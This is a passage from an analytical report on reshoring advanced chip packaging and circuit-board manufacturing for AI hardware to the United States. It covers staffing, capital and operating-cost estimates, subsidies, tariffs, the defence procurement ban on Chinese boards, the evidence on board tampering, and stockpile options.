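Companies can move faster still at sites they already run. Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026) describes an expansion for AI packaging in Gwangju, where Amkor has operated since the 1990s. Such a site already has trained staff, approved suppliers and customers who know its work. Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reports that TSMC has begun mass production at its first packaging plant in Chiayi and plans two more facilities there. TSMC broke ground in Chiayi in 2024, so the first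 plant took about two years.

Taiwan will therefore keep adding capacity while the Arizona plants start up, so its share of accelerator packaging may not fall. If Taiwan's lines stopped, American designers could send their most urgent orders to Arizona, provided they had already qualified their products there and had memory and substrates in stock.

### Finding the staff

Amkor now expects to employ more than 3,500 people in Arizona. TSMC projects over 18,000 on-site employees once its Arizona campus is complete. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* reports more than 3,500 workers there. SK hynix plans about 1,000 jobs in Indiana.

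Amkor and TSMC will draw on the same labour market in Arizona. According to TSMC, a local development council counts more than 140,000 jobs around Phoenix in occupations relevant to semiconductors. Amkor and TSMC's campus would together need roughly 18,000 more people, about 13% of that number. This figure may overstate TSMC's own hiring, since some of the on-site staff may work for its suppliers. Intel also runs a large wafer factory on the other side of the city.

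Companies can train people for many of these jobs. TSMC offers free training programmes and says its technician jobs do not require a college degree. According to NIST, the federal award to Amkor includes $7 million for its workforce. That was $3,500 for each of the 2,000 jobs planned at the time. Amkor now plans more jobs, so it is at most $2,000 for each, or two weeks' pay at a hypothetical trainee wage of $25 an hour.

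Experienced engineers are harder to find, because almost nobody in the United States has run a CoWoS line or made large substrates in volume. Amkor and TSMC can send people from their Asian plants, though those plants are expanding too. TTM could train staff for Wisconsin at its Chinese factory, which already makes data-centre boards. Few members of Schild's association have comparable experience. If American board makers learn only as fast as WUS expected to in Thailand, they will need up to two years after opening a plant to reach good yields.

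## Cost models: what reshoring would add to the price of AI hardware

Reshoring packaging or circuit boards involves three costs: building the plant, running it at American wages, and any price increase passed on to customers. A subsidy can help with the first, but the owner has to pay the second every year. Studies of reshoring often report only one of the three. The upfront capital can run to billions of dollars, and the yearly cost gap with Asia can be large enough to close a factory, but both add little to the price of a finished AI server.

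### Economy-wide estimates of capital

In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, published *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*. The report estimates that if every major region made all the chips it used, the total cost would be $900 billion to $1.225 trillion upfront, plus $45 billion to $125 billion a year. The low figures assume one local company at each stage of production, and the high figures assume three.

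| Stage | Upfront cost | Added yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and licensed designs | $10bn–30bn | $3bn–10bn |
| Chip design | $30bn–95bn | $10bn–35bn |
| Manufacturing equipment | $90bn–275bn | $20bn–60bn |
| Materials | $15bn–40bn | $5bn–10bn |
| Manufacturing, including packaging | $755bn–785bn | $7bn–10bn |

BCG and SIA calculated that chip prices would rise by 35% to 65% if chip companies passed on the full cost of making each region self-sufficient. That range is a poor guide to the cost of reshoring packaging or boards, because much of the increase would pay for each region to develop its own chip designs, software and machines. A country doesn't need to do that to package chips at home. The extra yearly cost of running factories in more expensive places was only about 2% of 2019 chip sales.

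Spreading the upfront cost over ten years and adding the yearly cost gives 32% to 58% of 2019 sales, close to the published range. The same calculation for manufacturing alone gives about 20%. BCG and SIA also estimated that American companies' production costs would rise by about 15% if they made all their own chips in the United States.

The SIA had a reason to publicise the trillion-dollar figure, because it makes the $20 billion to $50 billion of federal incentives the same study recommended for chip factories look modest. The estimate also covers demand in 2019, before the AI boom.

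McKinsey Global Institute's *Ramping up manufacturing in America?*, published in May 2026, gives a newer estimate that covers all manufactured goods. It starts with $760 billion of yearly imports that it classes as exposed, meaning that they meet at least two of three criteria: the product is critical, it comes from three or fewer economies, and it comes mostly from countries whose foreign policy differs from America's. For each product, the institute divides the amount the United States uses by the amount its factories could make at full capacity. The ratio for chipmaking machinery is just over 2, because the United States imported about $20 billion of it in 2025 and could make about $15 billion. The ratio for AI servers is more than 10.

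The institute then compiled public estimates of plant costs. Factories for the exposed imports would cost about $500 billion, factories for the exposed components inside them another $500 billion, and factories for all the remaining components about $1 trillion. Electronics accounts for roughly 40% of the $2 trillion total. The institute says the total could be wrong by a factor of two. The total also leaves out mines, power supply and infrastructure, so Rebecca Anderson, a senior fellow at the institute, said in McKinsey's *Made in America, again?* that the real figure would probably be higher.

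Running existing factories at higher capacity would help very little. The institute estimates that running all American plants at their busiest rate of the past decade would add $660 billion of output, but only $44 billion of that would be electronics, about 5% of what the country spends on electronics imports.

### Capital for packaging, substrates and boards

Estimates for the parts around the processor are much rougher. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in a 2022 study that federal chip incentives should also pay for advanced packaging, preferably beside new wafer factories. *Betting the House*, a later piece by the same writer in the newsletter Semi-Literate, estimated that each new packaging plant would need $750 million to $1.5 billion. That estimate is based on the values American chip companies gave for their packaging plants in China, which ranged from $200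 million to about $850 million, and assumes that an American plant would cost at least twice as much.

Amkor's $12 billion budget for Arizona is eight times the top of that range, though its campus is unusually large and will package AI chips. The method also tends to give low estimates, because companies usually value a plant in their accounts after writing off part of its cost.

Semi-Literate cites industry analysts who expected a modern American substrate factory to cost over $1 billion and take two years to build. An article in the trade publication SMT007 Magazine called for at least $1 billion of federal spending to establish substrate production. Both figures look low compared with the €1.7 billion that AT&S budgeted for its Malaysian plant.

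Prismark expects world sales of circuit boards to total about $96 billion in 2026, and the United States makes about 4% of that. Raising its share to 15% would require roughly $10.6 billion of extra output a year (11% of $96 billion), nearly three times what American factories make now.

The next step is to estimate what a plant costs per dollar of yearly output. A ratio from a working board factory would be best, but McKinsey Global Institute's figures give only an average across many industries, about $0.66 per dollar ($500 billion of factories for $760 billion of goods). That average includes phone and laptop assembly, which needs less machinery than pressing, drilling and plating boards, so the table also shows two higher ratios. The table compares each result with the $3 billion in grants proposed in a bill before Congress.

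| Plant cost per $1 of yearly output | Capital needed | $3bn in grants as a share |
|---|---|---|
| $0.66 (average for exposed imports) | $7.0bn | 43% |
| $1.00 (assumed) | $10.6bn | 28% |
| $1.50 (assumed) | $15.8bn | 19% |

Even the lowest share is higher than the share of cost covered by direct federal awards at most of the American plants now under construction. TTM's Syracuse plant received an award worth about 23% of its cost, and at that rate $3 billion would support $13 billion of investment. Grants of this size could pay for a meaningful part of the construction if companies wanted to build.

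The output needed for a 15% share also rises as the market grows. If board sales kept growing at Prismark's 12.5% a year until 2030, American factories would have to increase their output by about $19 billion from today's level, which would require nearly $13 billion of capital at the lowest ratio of capital to output.

### The yearly gap with Asia

The best evidence on running costs comes from chip factories. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity—but barriers to scale remain* compares plants that make older types of logic chip. After subsidies, an American plant costs about 10% more to build than one in Taiwan and up to 35% more to run. American subsidies mostly reduce construction costs and do little to lower running costs.

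McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* breaks down the cost gap between Taiwan and the United States. The institute modelled a factory making 400,000 wafers a year on a 28-nanometre process, and divided its lifetime costs by its output. Labour is less than 10% of the cost in Taiwan, but it accounts for about half of the gap. Roughly three quarters of the difference in labour costs comes from higher American wages, and most of the rest from lower output per hour. Construction costs at least twice as much in the United States, which accounts for another 30% to 40% of the gap. Machines and materials cost about the same everywhere, and American electricity is cheaper.

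The cost gap is probably wider for packaging, because it relies more on labour. BCG and SIA found that skilled manufacturing wages in the Asian countries that do most packaging were as much as 80% below American levels. Outsourced packaging firms' gross margin averaged only 17% between 2016 and 2019, so a 20% rise in production costs would have wiped it out. The American Semiconductor Innovation Coalition (2023) listed continuing subsidies and heavy automation among the conditions for such firms to expand in the United States. The wage and margin figures mostly describe simple packages, though, and labour should matter less for a CoWoS line, which uses expensive machines.

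AI circuit boards currently leave far more room for higher production costs. A factory that sold HDI boards at Victory Giant's 2025 prices but spent 35% more than Victory Giant to make them would still earn a gross margin of about 24%, compared with Victory Giant's 43.5%. But both margins depend on shortage prices. If prices fell by a quarter, the more expensive factory would sell its boards at a loss, while Victory Giant would still make a profit.

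Over time, the extra cost of making boards in America can exceed the cost of building the factories. If the $10.6 billion of added American boards cost 25% more than Asian ones (an assumed figure), the difference would be $2.6 billion a year. That would use up $3 billion of grants in about 14 months, and over ten years it would total nearly four times the lowest estimate of the capital needed. Customers, taxpayers or the factories' owners would have to cover it.

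Part of the gap should close as suppliers move in. Choi and colleagues found that a new overseas electronics plant typically pays 15% to 25% more for local supplies in its first two years than it would at home, and that local costs then fall by about 10% over five years. In their example, an assembly plant in northern Vietnam starts with higher costs than one in southern China, by 2.7% of revenue, but is 1% cheaper by 2031. Their model has no American location, and American wages will not fall to Vietnamese levels, so a plant in the United States may not see the second half of that recovery.

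Expanding abroad was also harder for board makers than for most electronics companies. Profits fell at about 27% of the electronics companies that expanded to new countries, compared with 34% of those that stayed at home, which suggests that expansion was not usually the cause of the decline. But Choi and colleagues list board makers among the groups in which companies that expanded did worse than those that stayed at home.

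### What buyers of computing would pay

A factory's costs can rise a great deal without much effect on the price of a data centre, because boards and packaging are a small part of that price. According to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, servers make up about 52% of the cost of building a data centre, and chips make up as much as 87% of the value of an AI server. In that case, all the server's other parts, including circuit boards, power supplies, cooling and the metal case, make up about 13%.

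Suppose reshoring doubled the price of every one of those other parts. A server would cost 13% more, and the whole data centre about 7% more:

0.52 × 0.13 × 100% = 6.8%

This is a generous limit for circuit boards, which are only part of the 13%. It could still be exceeded, because 87% is the highest share that CSIS gives for chips. In an ordinary server, chips are about 81% of the value, and the same calculation gives 10%. Storage and networking equipment also contain boards, and doubling the price of all their non-chip parts would add at most another 4%.

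Packaging needs a separate calculation because its cost is part of the chip price. Epoch AI estimates that packaging a B200 costs $1,100. If that cost doubled and Nvidia added the extra $1,100 to its price of about $32,000, the accelerator would cost 3.4% more. Substrates are part of the roughly $1,500 of B200 costs that remain after memory, packaging and dies. The table uses the B200's costs for every chip in the server.

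| What doubles in cost | Rise in accelerator price | Rise in data centre cost |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging, passed on dollar for dollar | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Packaging, substrate and other remaining costs, passed on dollar for dollar | 8% | 3.7% |
| Packaging, if Nvidia keeps its 80% gross margin | 17% | 7.8% |

The last row is much higher because keeping an 80% margin means charging $5 more for every extra $1 of cost. Nvidia would struggle to raise prices that much, because they already reflect what customers will pay for scarce accelerators, and a more expensive package does not make an accelerator more useful. Nvidia might absorb the extra $1,100, which is about 4% of its gross profit on each B200.

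A smaller increase is also more likely than a doubling. If McKinsey's 35% gap applied to packaging, it would add $385 to a B200, or about 1.2% of its price. CSIS quotes Morris Chang, TSMC's retired founder, as saying that chips cost 50% more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan. The same increase for the B200's logic dies would add about $450.

A general rise in chip prices would matter far more. CSIS estimates that chips account for about 54 cents of every dollar spent on data centres, so a 13% increase in their price would add as much as doubling the price of all the other server parts. It therefore matters whether a policy raises the cost of boards or the price of finished accelerators. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, supported the CSIS study and has an interest in showing that tariffs on chips are expensive. The calculation above relies on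 the chip share and the 52% share from McKinsey, not on the study's tariff scenarios.

Even a small percentage of data-centre spending is a large amount of money. CSIS expects the United States to spend more than $2.7 trillion on data centres by 2030, and 7% of that is over $180 billion. Boards alone would account for far less. Frost & Sullivan put world sales of boards for AI and high-performance computing at $6 billion in 2024, so doubling their price that year would have cost buyers worldwide another $6 billion.

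AI companies have already accepted price increases of this kind. The US price index for bare boards rose 45% in the year to July 2026, more than the running-cost gap in any of these studies, and cloud companies kept ordering. Customers who rent computing would notice an increase even less, because their fees also cover electricity, buildings and staff. A carmaker or a maker of medical scanners can less easily afford an increase, but would face the same higher price if a rule required it to buy American boards.

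### What the models leave out

The board example covers only board factories, which would still import their copper foil, glass cloth and resin. McKinsey Global Institute estimates that adding factories for exposed components would double the capital cost, and adding factories for all components would quadruple it. Boards may not follow the same pattern, but if they did, the $7 billion would rise to $14 billion or $28 billion.

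None of the capital estimates includes the cost of training staff. The SIA has projected that 67,000 new American semiconductor jobs could go unfilled by 2030. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) examines the shortage in detail, but only for wafer factories. Packaging and board plants need different skills but would compete for some of the same technicians.

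Low yields can add more to a new factory's costs than wages do in the early years. The cost of each good board is the cost of each board started, divided by the yield. A new factory with a 60% yield therefore spends 50% more on each good board than a rival with a 90% yield. If its running costs are also 35% higher, each good board costs about twice as much (1.35 × 1.5 = 2.03). A doubling of the price is plausible for a new factory's first year or two, though it looks extreme as a permanent result of reshoring.

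Running a plant below capacity also raises the cost of each unit. Equipment and construction make up nearly half the cost of a wafer in McKinsey Global Institute's model, and the owner has to pay for them whether or not the machines are running. If half of a factory's costs are fixed, each unit costs 17% more at 75% of capacity than at full capacity, and 50% more at half capacity. McKinsey says chip factories usually need to stay above 75% to do well. American board factories that opened near the end of the AI boom would face this problem while competing with Asian plants that had already paid off their machines.

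Shubham Singhal, who chairs the institute, points to advance purchase commitments as one way to reduce that risk. Governments promised to buy successful COVID vaccines before anyone knew which would work, so drug companies built production lines early. A similar promise to buy boards would encourage companies to build, but taxpayers would bear the loss if demand fell.

The models also leave out the main benefit of reshoring, which is protection against a supply cut-off. BCG and SIA give the example of C4F6, a gas used to etch memory chips. Its sales were only about $250 million in 2019, but losing one of the three largest producers could have cost makers of flash memory $10 billion to $18 billion in sales.

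The same reasoning can show how likely a board cut-off would have to be for domestic factories to be worth their extra cost. Suppose a cut-off stopped the sale of one million accelerators, a number invented for illustration. At Epoch AI's estimate of $25,600 of gross profit on each, the loss would be about $26 billion. If American factories could prevent all of it, paying an extra $2.6 billion a year for their boards would be worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off was at least 10% a year. If they could prevent only half, the chance would have to be at least 20%. This calculation leaves out the factories' capital cost and the losses of Nvidia's customers. The loss would also be smaller if some sales were delayed rather than cancelled.

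An American factory provides this protection only if it has already qualified its boards with the customer and can get materials during the cut-off. A factory in Malaysia, Thailand or Taiwan could offer much of the same protection against a Chinese ban at a lower cost, provided it did not depend on Chinese owners or materials. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) forecasts more packaging in South-East Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe, and growth in advanced packaging beside new wafer factories in the United States and Europe. Factories in Malaysia or Taiwan would help much less in a war or blockade that closed shipping routes across East Asia, and the extra cost of an American factory would be easier to justify as protection against that.

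## Policy results so far: subsidies, tariffs and purchasing rules

If American boards and packages cost more than Asian ones, subsidies pass the difference to taxpayers, tariffs to importers, and purchasing rules to government agencies and their contractors. The United States has used all three, but most of the subsidy money has gone to packaging. For circuit boards, it has relied mainly on tariffs and purchasing rules.

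### Subsidies for packaging

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing. Packaging plants could apply for grants, but circuit board factories could not. The few federal awards to board makers, such as the $30 million for TTM's Syracuse plant, came from the Defense Department.

The act also created an investment tax credit, usually called Section 48D. A company can claim 35% of what it spends on a plant that makes or packages chips, or that makes chipmaking machines. The rate was 25% until Congress raised it in 2025. The credit is refundable, so the Treasury pays it in full even to a company that owes little tax. It excludes materials, according to Read's *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*, so an American plant for build-up film or low-expansion glass cloth would presumably not qualify.

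To qualify for the credit, a company must begin construction by 31 December 2026. In July SEMI, an association of chip industry suppliers, asked Congress to extend the credit for several years and to include materials. There is no sign that Congress has agreed. The deadline also makes the credit's effect harder to judge, because a rush of construction starts could mean that companies are bringing plans forward to meet it rather than building more. TSMC broke ground on its latest Arizona factory on 4 December, 27 days before the deadline.

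SEMI, whose members receive the credit, says it has helped bring about hundreds of billions of dollars of announced investment in 28 states, but AI demand was rising at the same time. For Amkor's Arizona plant, the higher rate was worth an extra $700 million on a $7 billion plan. The company then added another $5 billion, citing customers' commitments. The subsidy probably helped bring the plant to Arizona, but demand better explains its size.

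### The circuit board bills

Two bills in Congress would extend help to circuit boards. Both have the same name, but they differ in what they would pay for.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 23 May 2025 | 19 May 2026 |
| Buyer's tax credit | 25%, for boards and substrates | 25%, for boards only |
| Grants | $3 billion | None |
| Last known action | Sent to three committees on the day of introduction | Sent to the Finance Committee on the day of introduction |

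The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Circuit Boards and Substrates Act* (2025) would favour grant applicants that expand American capacity or move a plant out of China. Applicants would need a plan to keep the plant running without more aid from the programme. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting Circuit Boards and Substrates Act* (2026) has the same title but does not cover substrates.

Neither bill had left committee by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *Protecting Circuit Boards and Substrates Act* (2025) and Congress Docket's *Protecting Circuit Boards and Substrates Act* (2026). Neither appears to have moved since. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

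The buyer's credit would address the yearly cost gap with Asia, which construction grants do not. A company that bought a $100 American board would get $25 off its taxes, bringing the cost to $75. American boards could therefore cost a third more than imports (100 ÷ 75 = 1.33) and still compete. That margin is close to the largest running-cost gap McKinsey found for chip factories, but far short of the doubled costs that a new plant with poor yields might face.

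The credit would also be expensive. American factories make about $3.8 billion of boards a year, so it could cost up to $960 million a year even if production did not increase. If the American share of the market rose to 15%, the cost could reach $3.6 billion a year, more than the entire grant programme. The credit would do little for servers assembled abroad, because a contractor in Taiwan or Mexico that pays no American tax could not use it. Neither bill's credit requires American materials, so a factory could import all its laminate and copper foil.

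### The 2018 tariffs on boards

In 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs on most Chinese circuit boards under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government respond to unfair foreign trade practices. The rate began at 10% and rose to 25% in 2019. China's share of direct U.S. circuit board imports fell from 46% in 2018 to 30.3% in 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. On 2024 imports of about $2.6 billion, that drop equals roughly $400 million in orders.

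Most of those orders probably went to Taiwan, which now supplies almost as much as China and far more than any other country. Some of the growth elsewhere may still benefit Chinese companies. SMT007 Magazine's *Before It Hits the Line* (2026) traces much of South-East Asia's growth in electronics to Chinese investment, and reports that Thailand is attracting a lot of new circuit board manufacturing.

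A tariff on one country may not help American factories. Suppose, using invented prices, that a board costs $100 from China, $110 from Taiwan and $135 from an American factory. A 25% tariff raises the Chinese price to $125, so the buyer switches to Taiwan. With the proposed tax credit, the American board would cost the buyer about $101, so the American factory would get the order and taxpayers would cover the difference.

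There is little sign that the tariffs revived American board making. The Global Electronics Association, then called IPC, put the American share of world production at about 4% in 2022, and Schild gave the same figure in 2025. American sales may have risen somewhat as the world market grew, but a steady share does not indicate a recovery. American factories have received many more orders since then, and the AI boom explains that better than the 2018 tariffs do.

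The tariffs probably caused much of the shift away from China, since the shift came after them and they gave buyers a direct reason to move. The pandemic and worsening relations with China also encouraged companies to look for other suppliers. The tariffs left a large gap because they did not cover phones and laptops, and Chinese boards kept arriving inside those products.

### Tariffs on chips, servers and materials

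In April 2025 President Trump exempted servers, computers and chips from his new country-by-country tariffs, but not bare boards. This worked against American assembly, because a company had to pay the tariff on a Taiwanese board it imported to build a server in Texas, but not on a finished server imported from Taiwan. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026.

In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% semiconductor tariff on a narrow group of accelerators, including Nvidia's H200, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. His order exempted accelerators for American data centres, so the tariff mostly affected those passing through the United States on their way to China. He also said in the order that a broader tariff might follow.

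The threat of a broader tariff may matter more than the tariff itself. Under a trade agreement announced the same month, Taiwanese companies that build chip plants in the United States can import a quota of chips free of Section 232 duties. That gave TSMC another reason to expand in Arizona, alongside the tax credit and customer demand. All three applied when it added $100 billion to its plans in July, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the tariff threat.

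American board makers complain that tariffs raise their costs. Schild told the Commission that many of the materials and machines they need come only from countries subject to tariffs. Suppose an American factory spends $60 on imported materials for each $135 board. A 15% tariff on the materials adds $9, which offsets more than a third of the $25 of protection that the factory gets from a tariff on a $100 Chinese board. Schild's association would be expected to welcome tariffs on foreign boards, which makes its complaint somewhat more credible, although the complaint also supports the case for grants.

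### The defence ban on Chinese boards

Congress passed a ban on Chinese boards in defence equipment in January 2021. The ban was to begin in 2023, according to Wifcon's *Additional Requirements Pertaining to Printed Circuit Boards*, but Congress later moved the date to 1 January 2027. The law, now in the U.S. Code as *Additional requirements pertaining to printed circuit boards*, bars the Defense Department from acquiring certain boards from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

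The ban is narrower than it sounds. For now it covers only boards in devices that route, connect, transmit or secure data and that commonly connect to a network. The board must also do one of the following:

- perform a mission-critical function in a product that is not commercial
- form part of a system for weapons, command and control, or other military missions
- form part of another information system that the contract identifies as sensitive

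The law exempts very small purchases, and the department can write rules that exempt commercial products if the supplier meets security standards. The department can also grant a waiver, but only if it creates no significant security concern, national security requires it, and no other country can supply suitable boards at a reasonable cost.

The law bans circuit boards from four named countries in defence electronics and allows them from anywhere else, so CNBC's story on EMSNow is wrong to say that defence electronics will legally have to come from the United States from next year. The ban applies only to contracts signed after the department issues a final rule, so it will not take effect on 1 January without one. On 2 July 2026 the department published an early notice asking for comments. In October, the Chinese business article *美国国防采购要排除中国PCB，本土企业先吵起来了* (Huxiu, 2026) reported that the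 exact scope still depended on the final rule.

The notice does not make clear whether the ban covers Chinese-owned plants abroad. Read's *U.S. Defense Acquisition Regulation Systems Seeks Public Comment on PCBs* reports that the notice describes the ban as covering companies "located in or controlled by" the four countries, but says the department will focus on where the bare board was made. If location is what counts, a board from a Chinese company's factory in Thailand could qualify.

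To get a waiver, a contractor would have to trace a board's materials and machines, and send the board to a trusted assembler or a government laboratory for testing. The law firm Wiley's *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026) gives the Defense Department's estimate that an assembler needs 8 to 16 months to become certified. An assembler that started when the notice appeared would finish between March and November 2027. The contractor would also have to protect the design files as controlled information, which the department says factories in the four countries cannot guarantee. Waivers for Chinese boards may therefore be almost impossible to get.

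The ban does not cover commercial AI servers for ordinary data centres, but it could cover a server that the military uses for command and control, even if a cloud company buys the same model. Crowell's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026) says officials would have to decide the limits of the commercial exemption contract by contract. Suppliers at every level would also have to keep records if their parts might end up in a system covered by the ban.

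The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, wants another 36 months after the final rule before the requirements apply to commercial products. Schild's association opposes any delay. Its members would gain orders from the ban, and the technology companies would have to pay for new suppliers and paperwork.

Those gains would be small. Huxiu cites an estimate by Citi that aerospace and defence boards are worth about $1.4 billion a year worldwide, and that the ban affects less than 1% of demand for Chinese boards. Schild says American factories already make almost all the boards in defence systems. The ban can stop that work from moving abroad but can bring little more of it to America.

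An older rule also suggests that a defence purchasing ban is not enough to create an industry. Since 2018, US law has barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese rare earth magnets, with exceptions that include most electronic devices (*Acquisition of sensitive materials from non-allied foreign nations*, 2022). Defence suppliers were still exposed when China restricted magnet exports in 2025.

In July 2026 Trump ordered the department to tighten waivers, map its supply chains and find alternatives to "unreliable foreign suppliers". The order provides no new money and sets no purchase quantities, according to the lawyers Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues (2026), and most of it needs further rules before it binds contractors. It does not yet give board makers the reliable demand they told Congress they lack.

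### The evidence of tampering

Mike Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, told CNBC that a compromised board could send data to China, slow a system down or make a munition land in the wrong place. Al Shaffer, a former defence official, said boards are the easiest place to interfere with electronics because an attacker can hide things between the layers.

An ordinary bare board cannot run code, since it contains only wiring and insulation. To do what Cadenazzi describes, an attacker would have to bury a small chip in the board, or add one when the other components are attached, and connect it to power and a useful signal. It would be simpler to make some of the wiring too thin, so that the board fails early.

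There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a Chinese factory sabotaging a board in this way. Schild told the Commission that there were "multiple, well-documented reports" of tampering, but his examples were unexplained communication devices in solar inverters and port cranes. Those were extra devices in finished equipment, and the reports did not show that anyone had used them for an attack.

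The best-known claim about server boards is Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 report that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins showed that such an attack is possible by soldering a $2 chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall and using it to take control of the device.

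In one well-documented case of hardware tampering, US National Security Agency staff intercepted shipments of network equipment and installed surveillance devices, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. A board from a trusted factory can therefore still be tampered with on its way to the customer.

Nvidia and its assemblers inspect all their boards with X-rays and image-recognition software, according to EMSNow. Comparing an X-ray with the original design can reveal an added chip or a missing wire. This is harder on AI boards because dozens of layers overlap in the image and thick copper blocks some X-rays. A three-dimensional scan can separate the layers but takes much longer, and cutting a board open destroys it. Electrical tests find broken or altered connections but can miss a hidden chip that stays inactive. None of these methods would reliably find a malicious circuit inside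 a component that looks normal from the outside.

The security case for restricting where circuit boards are made is strongest for weapons, because one failure could kill people and there are few enough boards to test carefully. It is weaker for commercial data centres, whose operators can also watch for unexpected network traffic. The risk of tampering is a poor reason to insist on American boards in particular, because buying from a trusted factory in Japan or Taiwan would reduce it too.

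### Allied supply and stockpiles

The best argument for full reshoring is that allied factories could become unreachable. Schild points out that many friendly countries are at the end of long shipping routes, which wars, pirates and bad weather have interrupted before. Asia makes about 90% of the world's boards, so a war there could cut off both Chinese and allied supplies. He also argues that a country loses skills when it makes only military boards. New methods usually appear first in commercial products, and American factories that don't make those products have to develop the methods later with their defence customers.

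Supporters of allied supply can reply that Taiwan, Japan and South Korea already have the factories, skilled staff and customers. American buyers moved a sixth of their direct imports out of China in six years without building a domestic industry, and an American board factory would still depend on Japan for glass cloth and copper foil. Japan also turned to partnerships for rare earths after 2010, with countries including Australia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, though its dependence on China fell only slowly.

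Stockpiles are the fastest option, but a government could not sensibly store finished AI boards, because each fits one product and may be obsolete within a year or two. The metal finish on a bare board also deteriorates, typically within 6 to 12 months. A company such as Nvidia could still keep three months' supply for each current product and use the oldest boards first, losing only the boards left over when the product is discontinued.

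A three-month stockpile of the world's AI and high-performance computing boards would have cost about $1.5 billion at 2024 sales. If storage and financing cost 10% of its value a year (an assumed rate), holding it would cost $150 million a year, far less than the $2.6 billion a year in extra production costs in the earlier reshoring example. However, the stockpile would cover only a short interruption, and the market has grown since 2024.

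Laminate and glass cloth are easier to stockpile because many board designs can use the same grade. Dry glass cloth can keep for years and cured laminate for a year or more, but prepreg, the half-cured sheet that bonds the layers, usually lasts only a few months. A board factory needs all three, so a stockpile of laminate alone would not keep it running for long. The stockpile would also have to be near working factories, which for most AI boards are in Asia.

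The table gives a rough judgement of how well each option would work against different threats.

| Threat | American board plants | Allied board plants | Stockpiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| China stops selling boards to named American companies | Useful once customers approve their boards | Useful sooner and probably cheaper | Finished boards cover a few months |
| Glass cloth or resin runs short | Little help | Little help | Cloth and laminate help |
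| War or blockade in East Asia | Useful while materials last | Plants in Canada or Europe may help | Materials keep American plants running longer |

Governments also tend to neglect stockpiles. The Commission reports that an American reserve of drug ingredients was supposed to hold two years' supply but held 1% of that in March 2024. Buying board materials for a stockpile in 2026 would likely worsen the shortage, so a government or company would do better to sign contracts now for delivery when new glass and foil plants open.
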